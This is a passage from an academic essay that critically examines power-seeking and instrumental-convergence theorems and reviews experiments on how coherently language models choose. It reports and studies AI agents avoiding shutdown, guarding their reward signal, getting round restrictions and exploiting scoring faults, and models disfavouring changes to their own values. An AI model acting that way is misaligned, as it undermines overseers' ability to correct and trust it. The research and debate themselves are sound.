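One of their examples shows that replacing an optimal agent with a limited one can reverse which of two choices gives it more power. We wouldn't say that somebody who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, even though she could in principle pick the winning numbers. In the example, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two end states, or right, where there are three. One of the three is easy to reach, but each of the others requires one exact action out of 10^(10^10), a number with ten billion zeros. With rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the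 left. A learner that tries actions at random will almost certainly never discover the two actions it needs. Going right then leaves it with one usable end state and an average reward of 1/2, so it has more power on the left.

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theory beyond optimal policies to "retargetable" decision-makers. Roughly, these are systems whose choices change when somebody changes a parameter, such as the reward function. For example, an agent might pick the best of our three end states 80 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, it still avoids shutdown most of the time in four of the six assignments. The extension would not apply to a program that picked shutdown whatever the rewards were, because changing them would not redirect it.

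In a forum discussion of a post by Elstner, another participant summarised the theorems informally: training a given optimising process on most utility functions produces agents whose actions give them access to a wide range of states. Elstner disagreed, because the summary covers only the retargeting and leaves out the power-seeking itself, which Turner and Tadepalli prove in the appendix to their paper. Elstner also said that the paper is not about trained agents. Another point in the discussion was that it is weaker to show that a collection of agents with different goals tends to seek power than to show that one particular agent probably will. Elstner accepted this about Turner's work, but thought that later work by Victoria Krakovna points more directly towards individual trained agents.

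The distinction matters to a company that trains one system for its own purpose. Most six-digit codes won't open a given safe, but the person who set the code doesn't enter one at random. Engineers have much less control over a machine's goals than that person has over the lock, and how much they have is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle.

### Whether the counted goals are likely ones

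Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection more forcefully. An agent acts on its own values, so shuffled versions of those values aren't direct evidence of how it will behave. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime, but he is no more dangerous than before.

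Anyone using the theorem as a forecast would have to show that a slightly different design or training process could easily have given the machine one of the shuffled goals. The model includes no training or learning, so they can't show this from the model alone. In Kovarik and colleagues' terms, the model lacks something that the argument depends on.

Thorstad also suggests that even imperfect training would reliably teach a superintelligent machine that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. His example does not establish this. We know from meeting many people that most grow up unwilling to rob old ladies, but nobody has similar experience of superintelligent machines. His objection therefore removes a reason to think that harmful goals are likely, without showing that they are unlikely.

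Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. A machine that enters Dreamland can move among these states but can never leave. If the machine could settle in any of 98 states inside Dreamland or two outside it, and its rewards are independent and random, it will choose Dreamland 98 per cent of the time.

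A defender of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then engineers would have an easy way to make machines harmless. More plausibly, she could reply that a sensible machine would recognise that the 98 states are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but the original conclusion about shutdown depended on counting each state as a separate opportunity for a high reward, and the reply gives up that method. A theorist who uses the theorem therefore has to explain why her list of states, rather than a finer or coarser one, matches the differences that would matter to a real machine.

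### Being useful and being worth pursuing

A machine might not pursue power even if power would help it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. To predict what a machine will pursue, we need to know the drawbacks, the risks and the alternatives. We can't assume that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent machine, because what counts as a drawback depends on what the machine wants, which we are supposed to know nothing about.

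Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks what we can predict about its choices. He proves that, in a single decision between any two acts, the agent is just as likely to prefer one as the other. This helps explain the figure of 2/3 from the three end states. With all rewards drawn from 0 to 1, the agent is no more likely to choose either particular alternative than to choose shutdown. It is more likely to avoid shutdown than to choose it because "avoiding shutdown" covers both alternatives.

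He does find three biases. The agent tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. To illustrate the first, suppose the agent can choose an act with a certain outcome or either of two gambles, each with an even chance of two outcomes. All five outcomes are different. If we draw the value of every outcome from the same bell curve, the agent is about 37 per cent likely to choose the certain act and about 32 per cent likely to choose each gamble. Averaging two outcomes makes extreme values rarer, so a gamble is less often the best or the worst option.

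Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or improving one's own intelligence. In a particular decision, having more choices later can coincide with having more resources or power, but they are different things. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards preserving desires. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. Gallow's result is about how a rational agent chooses while it still has its present desires, so the two sides may partly be addressing different questions. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality,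 and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a more basic problem. People who say that power promotes most goals must explain what promoting a goal means, and he argues that neither of the two accounts he considers supports the conclusions about danger from AI.

### Power for an agent and power over people

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together: that power would be useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most of us want some money, but few would rob a bank to get it, partly because we also care about other people and the law. Someone arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe needs the third claim, so a theorem that supports only the first or second is not enough.

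In the theorem, power is an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent that wanted to save whales or help people would also try to increase this ability. Whether it would take anything away from humans depends on its goals and on what the humans were doing. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand whether or when seeking power in this sense disempowers others.

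Thorstad therefore thinks that the theorem's conclusion belongs to a later stage of the argument, after someone has shown that a machine wants to disempower humanity. Critics may then reply that people could switch the machine off, and a result about avoiding shutdown is relevant to that reply. It does not show that the machine would want to disempower anyone. A defender could try to connect avoiding shutdown with disempowerment by arguing that people threaten the machine's options. But Gallow has argued that disempowering people might itself close off options, since it could leave the machine with fewer agents to interact with.

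Part of the original worry remains despite these points. A machine might avoid shutdown without wanting to rule anybody, and this alone would be a serious problem for operators who had found a fault in it. They would need to know whether the machine can interfere with the off switch and what its training has taught it to value.

### Power as a wider choice of outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends part of the idea against Gallow and against Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about goals and environments. In his framework, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and its utilities for the final outcomes are random in a way that favours no outcome over another. Tarsney still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical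 of coherence arguments, which are meant to show that any highly optimised agent must do so.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

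We can apply this to shutdown by giving the agent an extra choice. It can accept shutdown now, or wait without losing any reward and then choose among shutdown and the two alternatives. Whatever its goal, it can do at least as well by waiting as by accepting shutdown now. Suppose again that the reward for shutdown ranges from 0 to 2 and the reward for each alternative from 0 to 1. With probability 1/3, one of the alternatives is best and the agent waits. With probability 2/3, shutdown is best and gives the same reward now or later. If the agent tosses a coin in that case, it waits with a total probability of 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

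This argument is better than counting end states, because it doesn't depend on how finely the modeller divides them. But it assumes that the agent loses nothing by waiting. If waiting involves even a tiny loss, an agent that prefers shutdown will accept shutdown at once, and the probability of waiting falls back to about 1/3. Tarsney admits that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs of this kind, and that one option will rarely, if ever, include everything another offers.

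A stronger kind of power gives a more reliable result. Suppose one position expands the agent's possible lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might if it made the agent better at pursuing any goal. Then an agent with random goals will almost certainly choose that position, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Power of this kind is useful for nearly any goal, but few real resources help with every goal.

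Tarsney also tries a more flexible definition that lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing two positions, much as Turner and colleagues do. The result is weaker, and one of his examples shows why. Going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries.

| Choice | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
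| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels A and B, going up becomes the same as the first lottery below, so going down counts as more powerful. But an agent that prefers A to B will always go up, and one that prefers B to A will always go down. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, these two preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't change what we should predict.

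He then proves that no definition of power can rank all of an agent's options without information about the agent's goals. So in many situations, knowing that power is useful for most goals won't help us predict what the agent will do. The main exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A position from which it could bring about almost any outcome offers nearly everything that any other position does, so we can predict, without knowing much about the agent's goals, that it will find that position attractive.

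Tarsney's results therefore support a prediction mainly about agents with a realistic chance of nearly complete control. Evidence that a particular machine will ever have that chance must come from elsewhere. Tarsney doesn't claim to have vindicated the whole argument for catastrophic risk. He is unsure how much weight to give it, partly because it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to train out of machines reliably.

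## Testing an ideal model against existing AI systems

A theorem about expected-utility maximisers applies to a machine only if the machine chooses at least roughly as a maximiser would. Researchers can now test whether existing AI systems choose this way. Most of these tests use language models, which are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text and then adjust to follow instructions. Some theorists doubt that such tests are very relevant to agent foundations.

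### Whether experiments would help

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair argues for doing without experiments, at least for now. He thinks it would be too dangerous to build a powerful agent just to study it. He also doesn't think the field is short of data. Chemists had to experiment because everyday observations could never have revealed the true theory of matter. With AI, he argues, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out their consequences. He compares this with computer science, where people invented general-purpose programming languages before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

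The longest reply came from an anonymous critic outside AI safety, the reader who found existing models already somewhat agentic. The critic argued that experiments show whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. In the critic's view, if a theory of agency explains nothing about humans or about language models, which are easy to question, people have little reason to trust it about machines that nobody has seen. The critic also wanted the theory to identify which parts of human and machine behaviour are agent-like, and thought this would take new data.

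The critic thought the track record of pure theory looks better than it is, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that did not. The critic added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, and quoted an old exchange about two groups trying to explain how the planets move, one looking for a simple rule and the other expecting only exceptions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had replied that the first group was closer to the truth about planets, but that the same attitude would work badly for finding out what makes people happy or start-ups succeed. Ngo then joined the discussion and said he had since changed his mind, and now thinks people should treat such subjects much more like physics.

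Another commenter defended pure theory by listing successes such as Einstein's thought experiments, Turing machines and Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Rolf Landauer derived the limit in 1961, and physicists confirmed it in the laboratory about fifty years later. The commenter added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that counting successes and failures ignores how valuable the successes were. The critic answered that scientists accepted these ideas only after checking them against observations.

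Turing's case supports Altair less than it first appears to. Altair described Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Other commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper was about whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement is provable, which is a question in pure mathematics. His work shows that pure theory can turn out to be useful, but it is not an example of someone choosing a practical goal and reaching it by theory alone. A list of successes also can't give us a success rate, because neither side counted the attempts. Ten successes would be an excellent record for twenty attempts but a terrible one for ten thousand.

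Altair's position is milder than his critics took it to be. He said in the discussion that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, and that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work he doesn't have one, so he has nothing to test. This is a reasonable defence for someone still looking for the right definitions. It doesn't apply to people who already use an ideal model to forecast what machines will do, because they are making a claim about the world. The expected-utility maximiser is the best model to test, since people have drawn the most forecasts from it.

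### The money pump

People who expect capable machines to resemble expected-utility maximisers often rely on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by its own standards. The best known is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and it pays 1 unit each time. It now has A again but is 3 units poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

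Nobody can exploit an agent in this way if its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Similar arguments defend the other conditions of expected-utility theory. These arguments give an agent a reason to avoid certain patterns of choice, but they imply much less about how real agents behave.

The agent loses only if somebody makes the offers. Training with rewards tends to remove a cycle that lowers a program's score, but not one that never comes up in training. The agent may also be able to look ahead. Suppose it knows that the trader will make exactly these three offers and will leave after any refusal. If the agent accepts B, it will then pay for A and end up where it started but 3 units poorer. If it refuses B, it keeps C and is only 1 unit poorer. It prefers C to A, so it refuses. It has made only one swap, which it was happy to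 make, and its preferences are still cyclic. Philosophers have designed more elaborate series of offers that exploit some agents that look ahead, but these require a more persistent trader.

An agent with gaps in its preferences need not end up worse off. Suppose a traveller can't say whether she prefers Cardiff or Bangkok, even when a small fee is added to one of them. She might swap a ticket to Cardiff for one to Bangkok, and then swap that for a ticket to Cardiff with a fee, which is worse than what she started with. She can prevent this without a utility function that ranks the two cities, as long as she never accepts anything worse than an option she has already given up.

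Finally, coherence puts almost no limit on what an agent wants. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option has transitive preferences, so no trader could drain its money through a cycle of trades, but it has no plans. Another coherent agent might want only to be switched off. So even if we knew that a machine was coherent, we would still need to find out whether it has lasting goals and acts on them.

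### Rankings without contradictions

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in 23 language models, using 500 statements about the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two statements at a time, asked which it would prefer to be true, and repeated the question with the order reversed. "Preference" here means only a tendency to choose one answer over another, so the researchers could measure it without deciding whether a machine wants anything.

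If a language model chose at random between the statements in each pair, a quarter of all sets of three statements would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in less than 1 per cent of sets in the largest models, and cycles were rarer in larger models than in smaller ones. They also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because the answers varied, they gave each statement a bell curve of utilities instead of one number. If two statements have average utilities of 2 and 1, and each curve has a variance of 0.5, the function predicts that the model will choose the statement with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time. The fitted functions' predictions were more accurate for larger models.

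Expected-utility theory also covers gambles, so the researchers asked about lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger systems, the utility of a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest language models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, whereas a perfect maximiser would always do so.

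Some of the results fit the ideal model badly. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, and found that the larger models' answers came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops quickly over the first few months and slowly after that. Suppose an agent calculates the value of a sum by dividing it by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It values $1,000 in twelve months at 1,000/13, or about 77, and $1,100 in thirteen months at 1,100/14, or about 79, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later it values the same two sums at 1,000 and 550, and takes the smaller one. An agent that reverses its plans like this is vulnerable to another kind of money pump.

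Among the statements about power, language models tended to give higher rankings to those in which an AI had more non-coercive power, but this tendency did not grow with model size. Larger models usually ranked coercive power lower. They also gave lower rankings to futures in which somebody had changed the models' own values. The usual arguments about goal preservation would lead us to expect this, though Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present systems actively resist being changed.

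One objection to this kind of study is that the answers had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models from ten providers and made them do the tasks they chose. The researchers stopped them after 300 tokens, or pieces of words, on the longest tasks, but the models did not know this would happen. Again, the more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task if it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than if it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, choosing them over comparable baseline questions only about one time in seven.

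These are regularities in what language models do, not just in what they say they prefer. But several of the models also strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position, first or second. Wang and colleagues corrected for this bias statistically. That is sensible if we want to know what a language model would choose without the bias, but an ideal maximiser would not need the correction.

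### Rankings that break when the statements change

Philosophers often complain that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues reported carry over to new statements. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent chooser should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one. If a language model picks the fourth version over another statement 50 per cent of the time, but picks the better fifth version only 48 per cent of the time, it fails the test for that ladder and statement.

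Across 16 set-ups, language models passed an average of 59.5 per cent of these tests, with scores ranging from 10 to 80 per cent. But when they compared two versions from one ladder directly, they put them in the intended order 97 per cent of the time. So they could usually tell which version was better, but often failed to act on this when comparing the versions with something else.

Larger language models were not consistently more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues tested all three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with and without written reasoning before it answered.

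| GPT-5.4 version | Tests passed without reasoning | Tests passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Language models also did better on some subjects than others. With reasoning, they passed 89 per cent of the tests on life and species, but only 39 per cent of those on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. People who write about personal freedom disagree more than people who write about saving species, and a system that has learned from all of them may answer like different people at different times.

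The gap between the results of Ajayi and colleagues and those of Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than it looks from the figures. A language model passes a test only if it gets all six steps of a ladder right. If it gets each step wrong 8 per cent of the time, independently, it will pass about 0.92^6, or 61 per cent, of the tests. Neighbouring versions on the ladder are also much more alike than a parrot and a change in the law, so mistakes are more likely.

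Another weakness of the test is that a language model passes if it gives the same answer for all seven versions, because its rate of choosing them never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, made by Anthropic, had the highest pass rate at 80.1 per cent, but its choices followed the ladder in only 58 per cent of cases, the lowest share of all. Part of its high score may therefore reflect choices that ignored the differences between versions. In a related study, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found large inconsistencies when six language models estimated how much a person would value flights, flats and hotels. Because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, the results are better evidence of their skill at describing people than of their own choices.

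### Whether the rankings affect anything else

An expected-utility maximiser also acts on its rankings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models do the same. They first repeated the ranking procedure, and the utilities they fitted correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each language model to write a competition entry, such as an essay or a grant proposal. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the language model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries and were not told which outcome was at stake.

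The outcome made no detectable difference. When the judges preferred one piece to the other, they chose the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is consistent with an even split. The language models could have written better pieces. When the researchers told them how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

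A defender of the ideal model could fairly reply to the comparison between prizes that a maximiser with nothing to lose by working hard would do its best for any good cause, even one low on its list. But the language models improved when urged to try harder, so they were not already doing their best for the prize. A better reply is that they may not have believed in the sponsor. When the prize was something harmful, however, the work was worse than with no prize, and the judges preferred it only 40.5 per cent of the time. So the stated outcome can affect behaviour, though this may be because developers train language models not to help with harmful projects.

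Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether a language model makes full use of its abilities when somebody gives it a goal. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − score from random actions) / (score with full use of its abilities − score from random actions).

Suppose a language model has to stack the two tallest of several blocks. Random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and we expect the model to average 17 cm, given how well it measures single blocks. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of the expected 2 cm improvement, so its goal-directedness is 75 per cent. This definition separates lack of effort from lack of skill, so a model that measures badly can still score 100 per cent.

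Most of the eight language models tested fell short of full goal-directedness, even in tasks with at most five blocks. Measurements of the blocks were noisy, and the language models had been told that they could repeat them. They took many measurements when the whole task was to estimate a height, but fewer when the estimate was part of building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro, made by Google, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Encouraging the language models to try hard helped only a little.

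Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only how strongly the language models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to be brief, so what looks like laziness could be the pursuit of another goal. The tests date from spring 2025 and exclude systems that reason at length before acting, because these kept inventing the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the agents of 2026, though the method still applies to them.

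In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI language model, in simple mazes drawn in text. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key 17 per cent of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

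Fetching the key in the maze with a door looks like instrumental reasoning, in which an agent takes an intermediate step because it serves the goal. The maze without a door makes this less certain. Keys nearly always matter in games and stories, so the language model may partly have learned to pick them up. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map that included its own position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. They argue that behaviour alone cannot establish a system's goals, because a system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill, or behave well for some other purpose.

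### Consistent and random mistakes

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent, meaning that a single goal describes their behaviour less well. Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving language models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error in a system's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They measured incoherence as variance / (bias² + variance).

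Suppose the right answer is 0. A program that always answers 3 has a bias² of 9 and a variance of 0, so its incoherence is 0. A program that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has an average answer of 0, so its bias² is 0, its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. Both are always off by 3, but the first is wrong in the same way every time, as we would expect from a machine competently pursuing the wrong goal.

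Hägele and colleagues gave language models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of model size depended on the task. In one family of language models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As they made the networks larger, bias fell faster than variance.

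The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but their measurements support a narrower claim. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 6 to 0.8 and variance falls from 4 to 1.2, incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The measure also compares answers with what the researchers wanted, so a machine secretly pursuing another goal by a different method each time would have high variance and appear incoherent.

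Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had well-specified objectives. If people train a machine on the wrong objective, they expect bias to dominate as the machine improves. This matters because the usual warning about ideal agents concerns machines with wrong objectives. The researchers also reduced variance by averaging several attempts, but this is rarely possible with actions in the real world, which often cannot be undone.

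### Why the measurements seem to disagree

People cite these studies for opposite conclusions about whether language models are coherent, but the researchers measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers measured | How a system that is not a maximiser could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether choices between statements form one ranking | By following any fixed order, such as the alphabet |
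| Wang and colleagues | Whether choices between tasks form one ranking when the language model has to do the task | By following fixed habits about kinds of task |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Whether the ranking holds when a statement gets better or worse | By ignoring the differences |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Whether a high-ranked prize leads to better work | By imitating how people write when the stakes are high |
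| Everitt and colleagues | How fully a language model uses its skills for a goal in the prompt | By having learned a good routine for that kind of task |
| Hägele and colleagues | Whether repeated errors are all alike | By always making the same mistake |

A single program could easily produce all the main results. Suppose it has learned a stable ranking of statements from its training text, doesn't use that ranking when writing essays, and makes more random errors the longer it works. Its rankings would contain few cycles, prizes would not affect its essays, and it would become less coherent on long tasks. It would be far from an expected-utility maximiser, even though a utility function would describe its answers to one kind of question very well.

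Researchers disagree mainly about whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that they do, Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern, and Hägele and colleagues found that it depends on the task. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that more capable language models give more consistent answers when they choose among a fixed set of options. Nobody has shown that this consistency extends to everything they do.

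### What misbehaving agents confirm

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported AI agents that got round restrictions, exploited faults in how people scored their work, or did things nobody had asked for. Many people thought this confirmed the old warnings about ideal agents. How strongly the reports support those warnings depends on how likely the same behaviour would be if the warnings were wrong.

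Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent plans like a maximiser, and we then learn that it got round a restriction to finish its task. If a maximiser would do this 90 per cent of the time and any other kind of agent 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or 27 per cent. If other agents would do it just 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69 per cent. Interpreting the incident is therefore mainly a matter of estimating how likely other kinds of agent would be to do the same thing.

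At least four of them deserve checking:

- **Habits from training.** Developers may have rewarded an agent for finishing tasks even when it cut corners. It would then cut corners in similar situations without working out what serves a goal. Changing the situation so that cutting corners no longer helps would show whether it stops.
- **Imitation of text.** Language models learn from stories about rebellious machines and from articles that predict such behaviour. If an agent resists shutdown only when the scene resembles those stories, imitation is the better explanation.
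- **A flawed test.** Somebody may have told the agent to succeed at all costs, failed to say what it was not allowed to do, or built a test that was easy to mistake for a game. Clearer instructions should then remove the behaviour.
- **Random error.** If one run in ten thousand goes badly wrong by chance and a company does a million runs, it will see about a hundred incidents. Repeating the same situation many times would show whether the agent does the same thing again.

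These explanations matter because they lead to different expectations about what the agent will do next, even though an agent that breaks into a computer out of habit does as much damage as one that planned the break-in. A habit should show up only in situations like those in training, while a maximiser would find new ways to reach its goal in situations that its developers never considered.

The hundred-day agent suggests a better test than waiting for incidents. With a 5 per cent chance of disconnection, it guards its reward signal if it has at least 22 days left to run, and with a 10 per cent chance it does so if it has at least 12. An engineer could give a program a similar choice and vary the chance of disconnection and the time left. A program that planned like a maximiser would change its behaviour near those thresholds, but one that was repeating a familiar story would have no reason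 to. The engineer should make the program learn the chance of disconnection from experience, because a language model that reads the numbers in its instructions may simply calculate the answer.

### Predictions and explanations after the fact

An observation supports a theory more if researchers used the theory to predict it than if they fitted the theory to it afterwards. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts "accommodation". The difference matters because someone who already knows the result can keep adjusting her model until it fits. Suppose she has twenty versions of a model, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of matching the facts by luck. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if she had committed to one version beforehand.

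Theorists made some of the relevant predictions early. Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that machines would have an incentive to acquire resources and resist interference, long before anybody could observe an AI agent getting round a restriction. They deserve some credit for this, but they were writing about superintelligent machines and did not predict how often weaker ones would behave this way or under what conditions. Their prediction was so vague that it would have survived even if no agent had misbehaved by 2026, so its success counts for less.

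The hot mess theory also came before the main experiments, and it predicts nearly the opposite. Both sides can claim some successful predictions because the same systems can show fewer cycles among fixed choices and more random errors in long tasks.

A clearer case of prediction from an ideal theory came up in the discussion of *Agent foundations*. Nate Showell had complained that researchers mostly fit their theories to humans and existing AI systems, and compared the field to string theory in physics. Cole Wyeth, a mathematician working on the theory behind AIXI, replied that he had predicted language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's weighting of programs, using only the examples in their input and no further training, and they apparently were. He called the connection very loose. The result concerns how AIXI predicts what will happen, not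 how it chooses actions, so it doesn't support forecasts about machines that seize their reward signals.

Researchers who want stronger evidence can write down their predictions before the next generation of systems appears. The predictions should specify the behaviour, the conditions under which it will occur, and roughly how often it will occur. They should also include something that rival explanations imply is unlikely.

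### From present systems to future ones

Researchers have to extrapolate even a well-confirmed result about present systems before it applies to the machines that agent theorists care about. The usual argument is that some tendency grows with capability among existing systems, so future systems, which will be more capable, will have more of it. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the measured range and that developers keep building AI in much the same way.

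Two trends can fit the same data but lead to very different predictions. Suppose that cycles made up 9, 5 and 3 per cent of choices in three generations of an AI system. The part above 1 per cent may be halving each generation, in which case the figure will settle at 1 per cent. Or the whole figure may be falling by about 42 per cent each generation, which would give 9, 5.2 and 3.0. With ordinary measurement error, nobody could tell these two patterns apart. Ten generations later, though, cycles would make up about 1 per cent of choices in the first case and 0.01 per cent in the second.

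Developers' choices also affect the trend. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their test as a reward in training to make agents more coherent, and Everitt and colleagues note that developers could train directly on their measure of goal-directedness. If companies do this because customers want reliable agents, the inconsistencies in current systems will be a poor guide to how future systems behave. But training a system to pass a coherence test may improve its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere, so the same tests would be weaker evidence of coherence.

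Humans run companies and build rockets even though they break the rules of expected-utility theory, so a fairly high level of capability doesn't require ideal choice. This may not hold far beyond the human level, or in machines that are under much stronger pressure to be consistent than people are.

### What would count against the ideal model

Experiments on language models provide evidence about the forecast that machines will choose more like maximisers as they become more capable, though they can't refute a proof about perfect choosers. Defenders of the forecast can reasonably set aside some results that seem to count against it, but each of their replies works only under certain conditions.

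| Finding | A reasonable reply | What would make the reply fail |
|---|---|---|
| Language models make random errors in long tasks | They are not yet capable enough | Much more capable systems that finish such tasks still have the same inconsistencies |
| A high-ranked prize does not improve their work | They did not believe in the prize | They ignore prizes that they have repeatedly received |
| An agent does not guard its reward signal | It does not know that anyone could disconnect the signal | It uses that knowledge in other tasks but still doesn't guard, even when guarding would clearly pay |
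| Preferences change with the wording of a question | The wording gave it different information | The changes remain after it has compared the wordings and agreed that they mean the same |

The reply that present systems are not capable enough is the easiest to abuse. Nate Soares, in a passage that the anonymous critic quotes, expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", and thinks their behaviour will depend on how they sort out their internal conflicts. On that view, we should expect the systems of 2026 to be incoherent. The view could be right, but it makes every failure to find a maximiser compatible with the theory until systems reach some unspecified level of capability. A defender can avoid this by saying in advance which tasks a system must be able to do before she would expect it to choose consistently, and what results from such a system would change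 her mind.

Critics should make a similar commitment. Someone who thinks language models only imitate text can explain away almost any single incident, because some text somewhere describes a machine behaving that way. It would be much harder to explain away an agent that weighed costs and probabilities correctly in situations unlike anything in its training, changed its methods when its goal changed, and did the same each time researchers repeated the test.

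## Deciding what the model may guide

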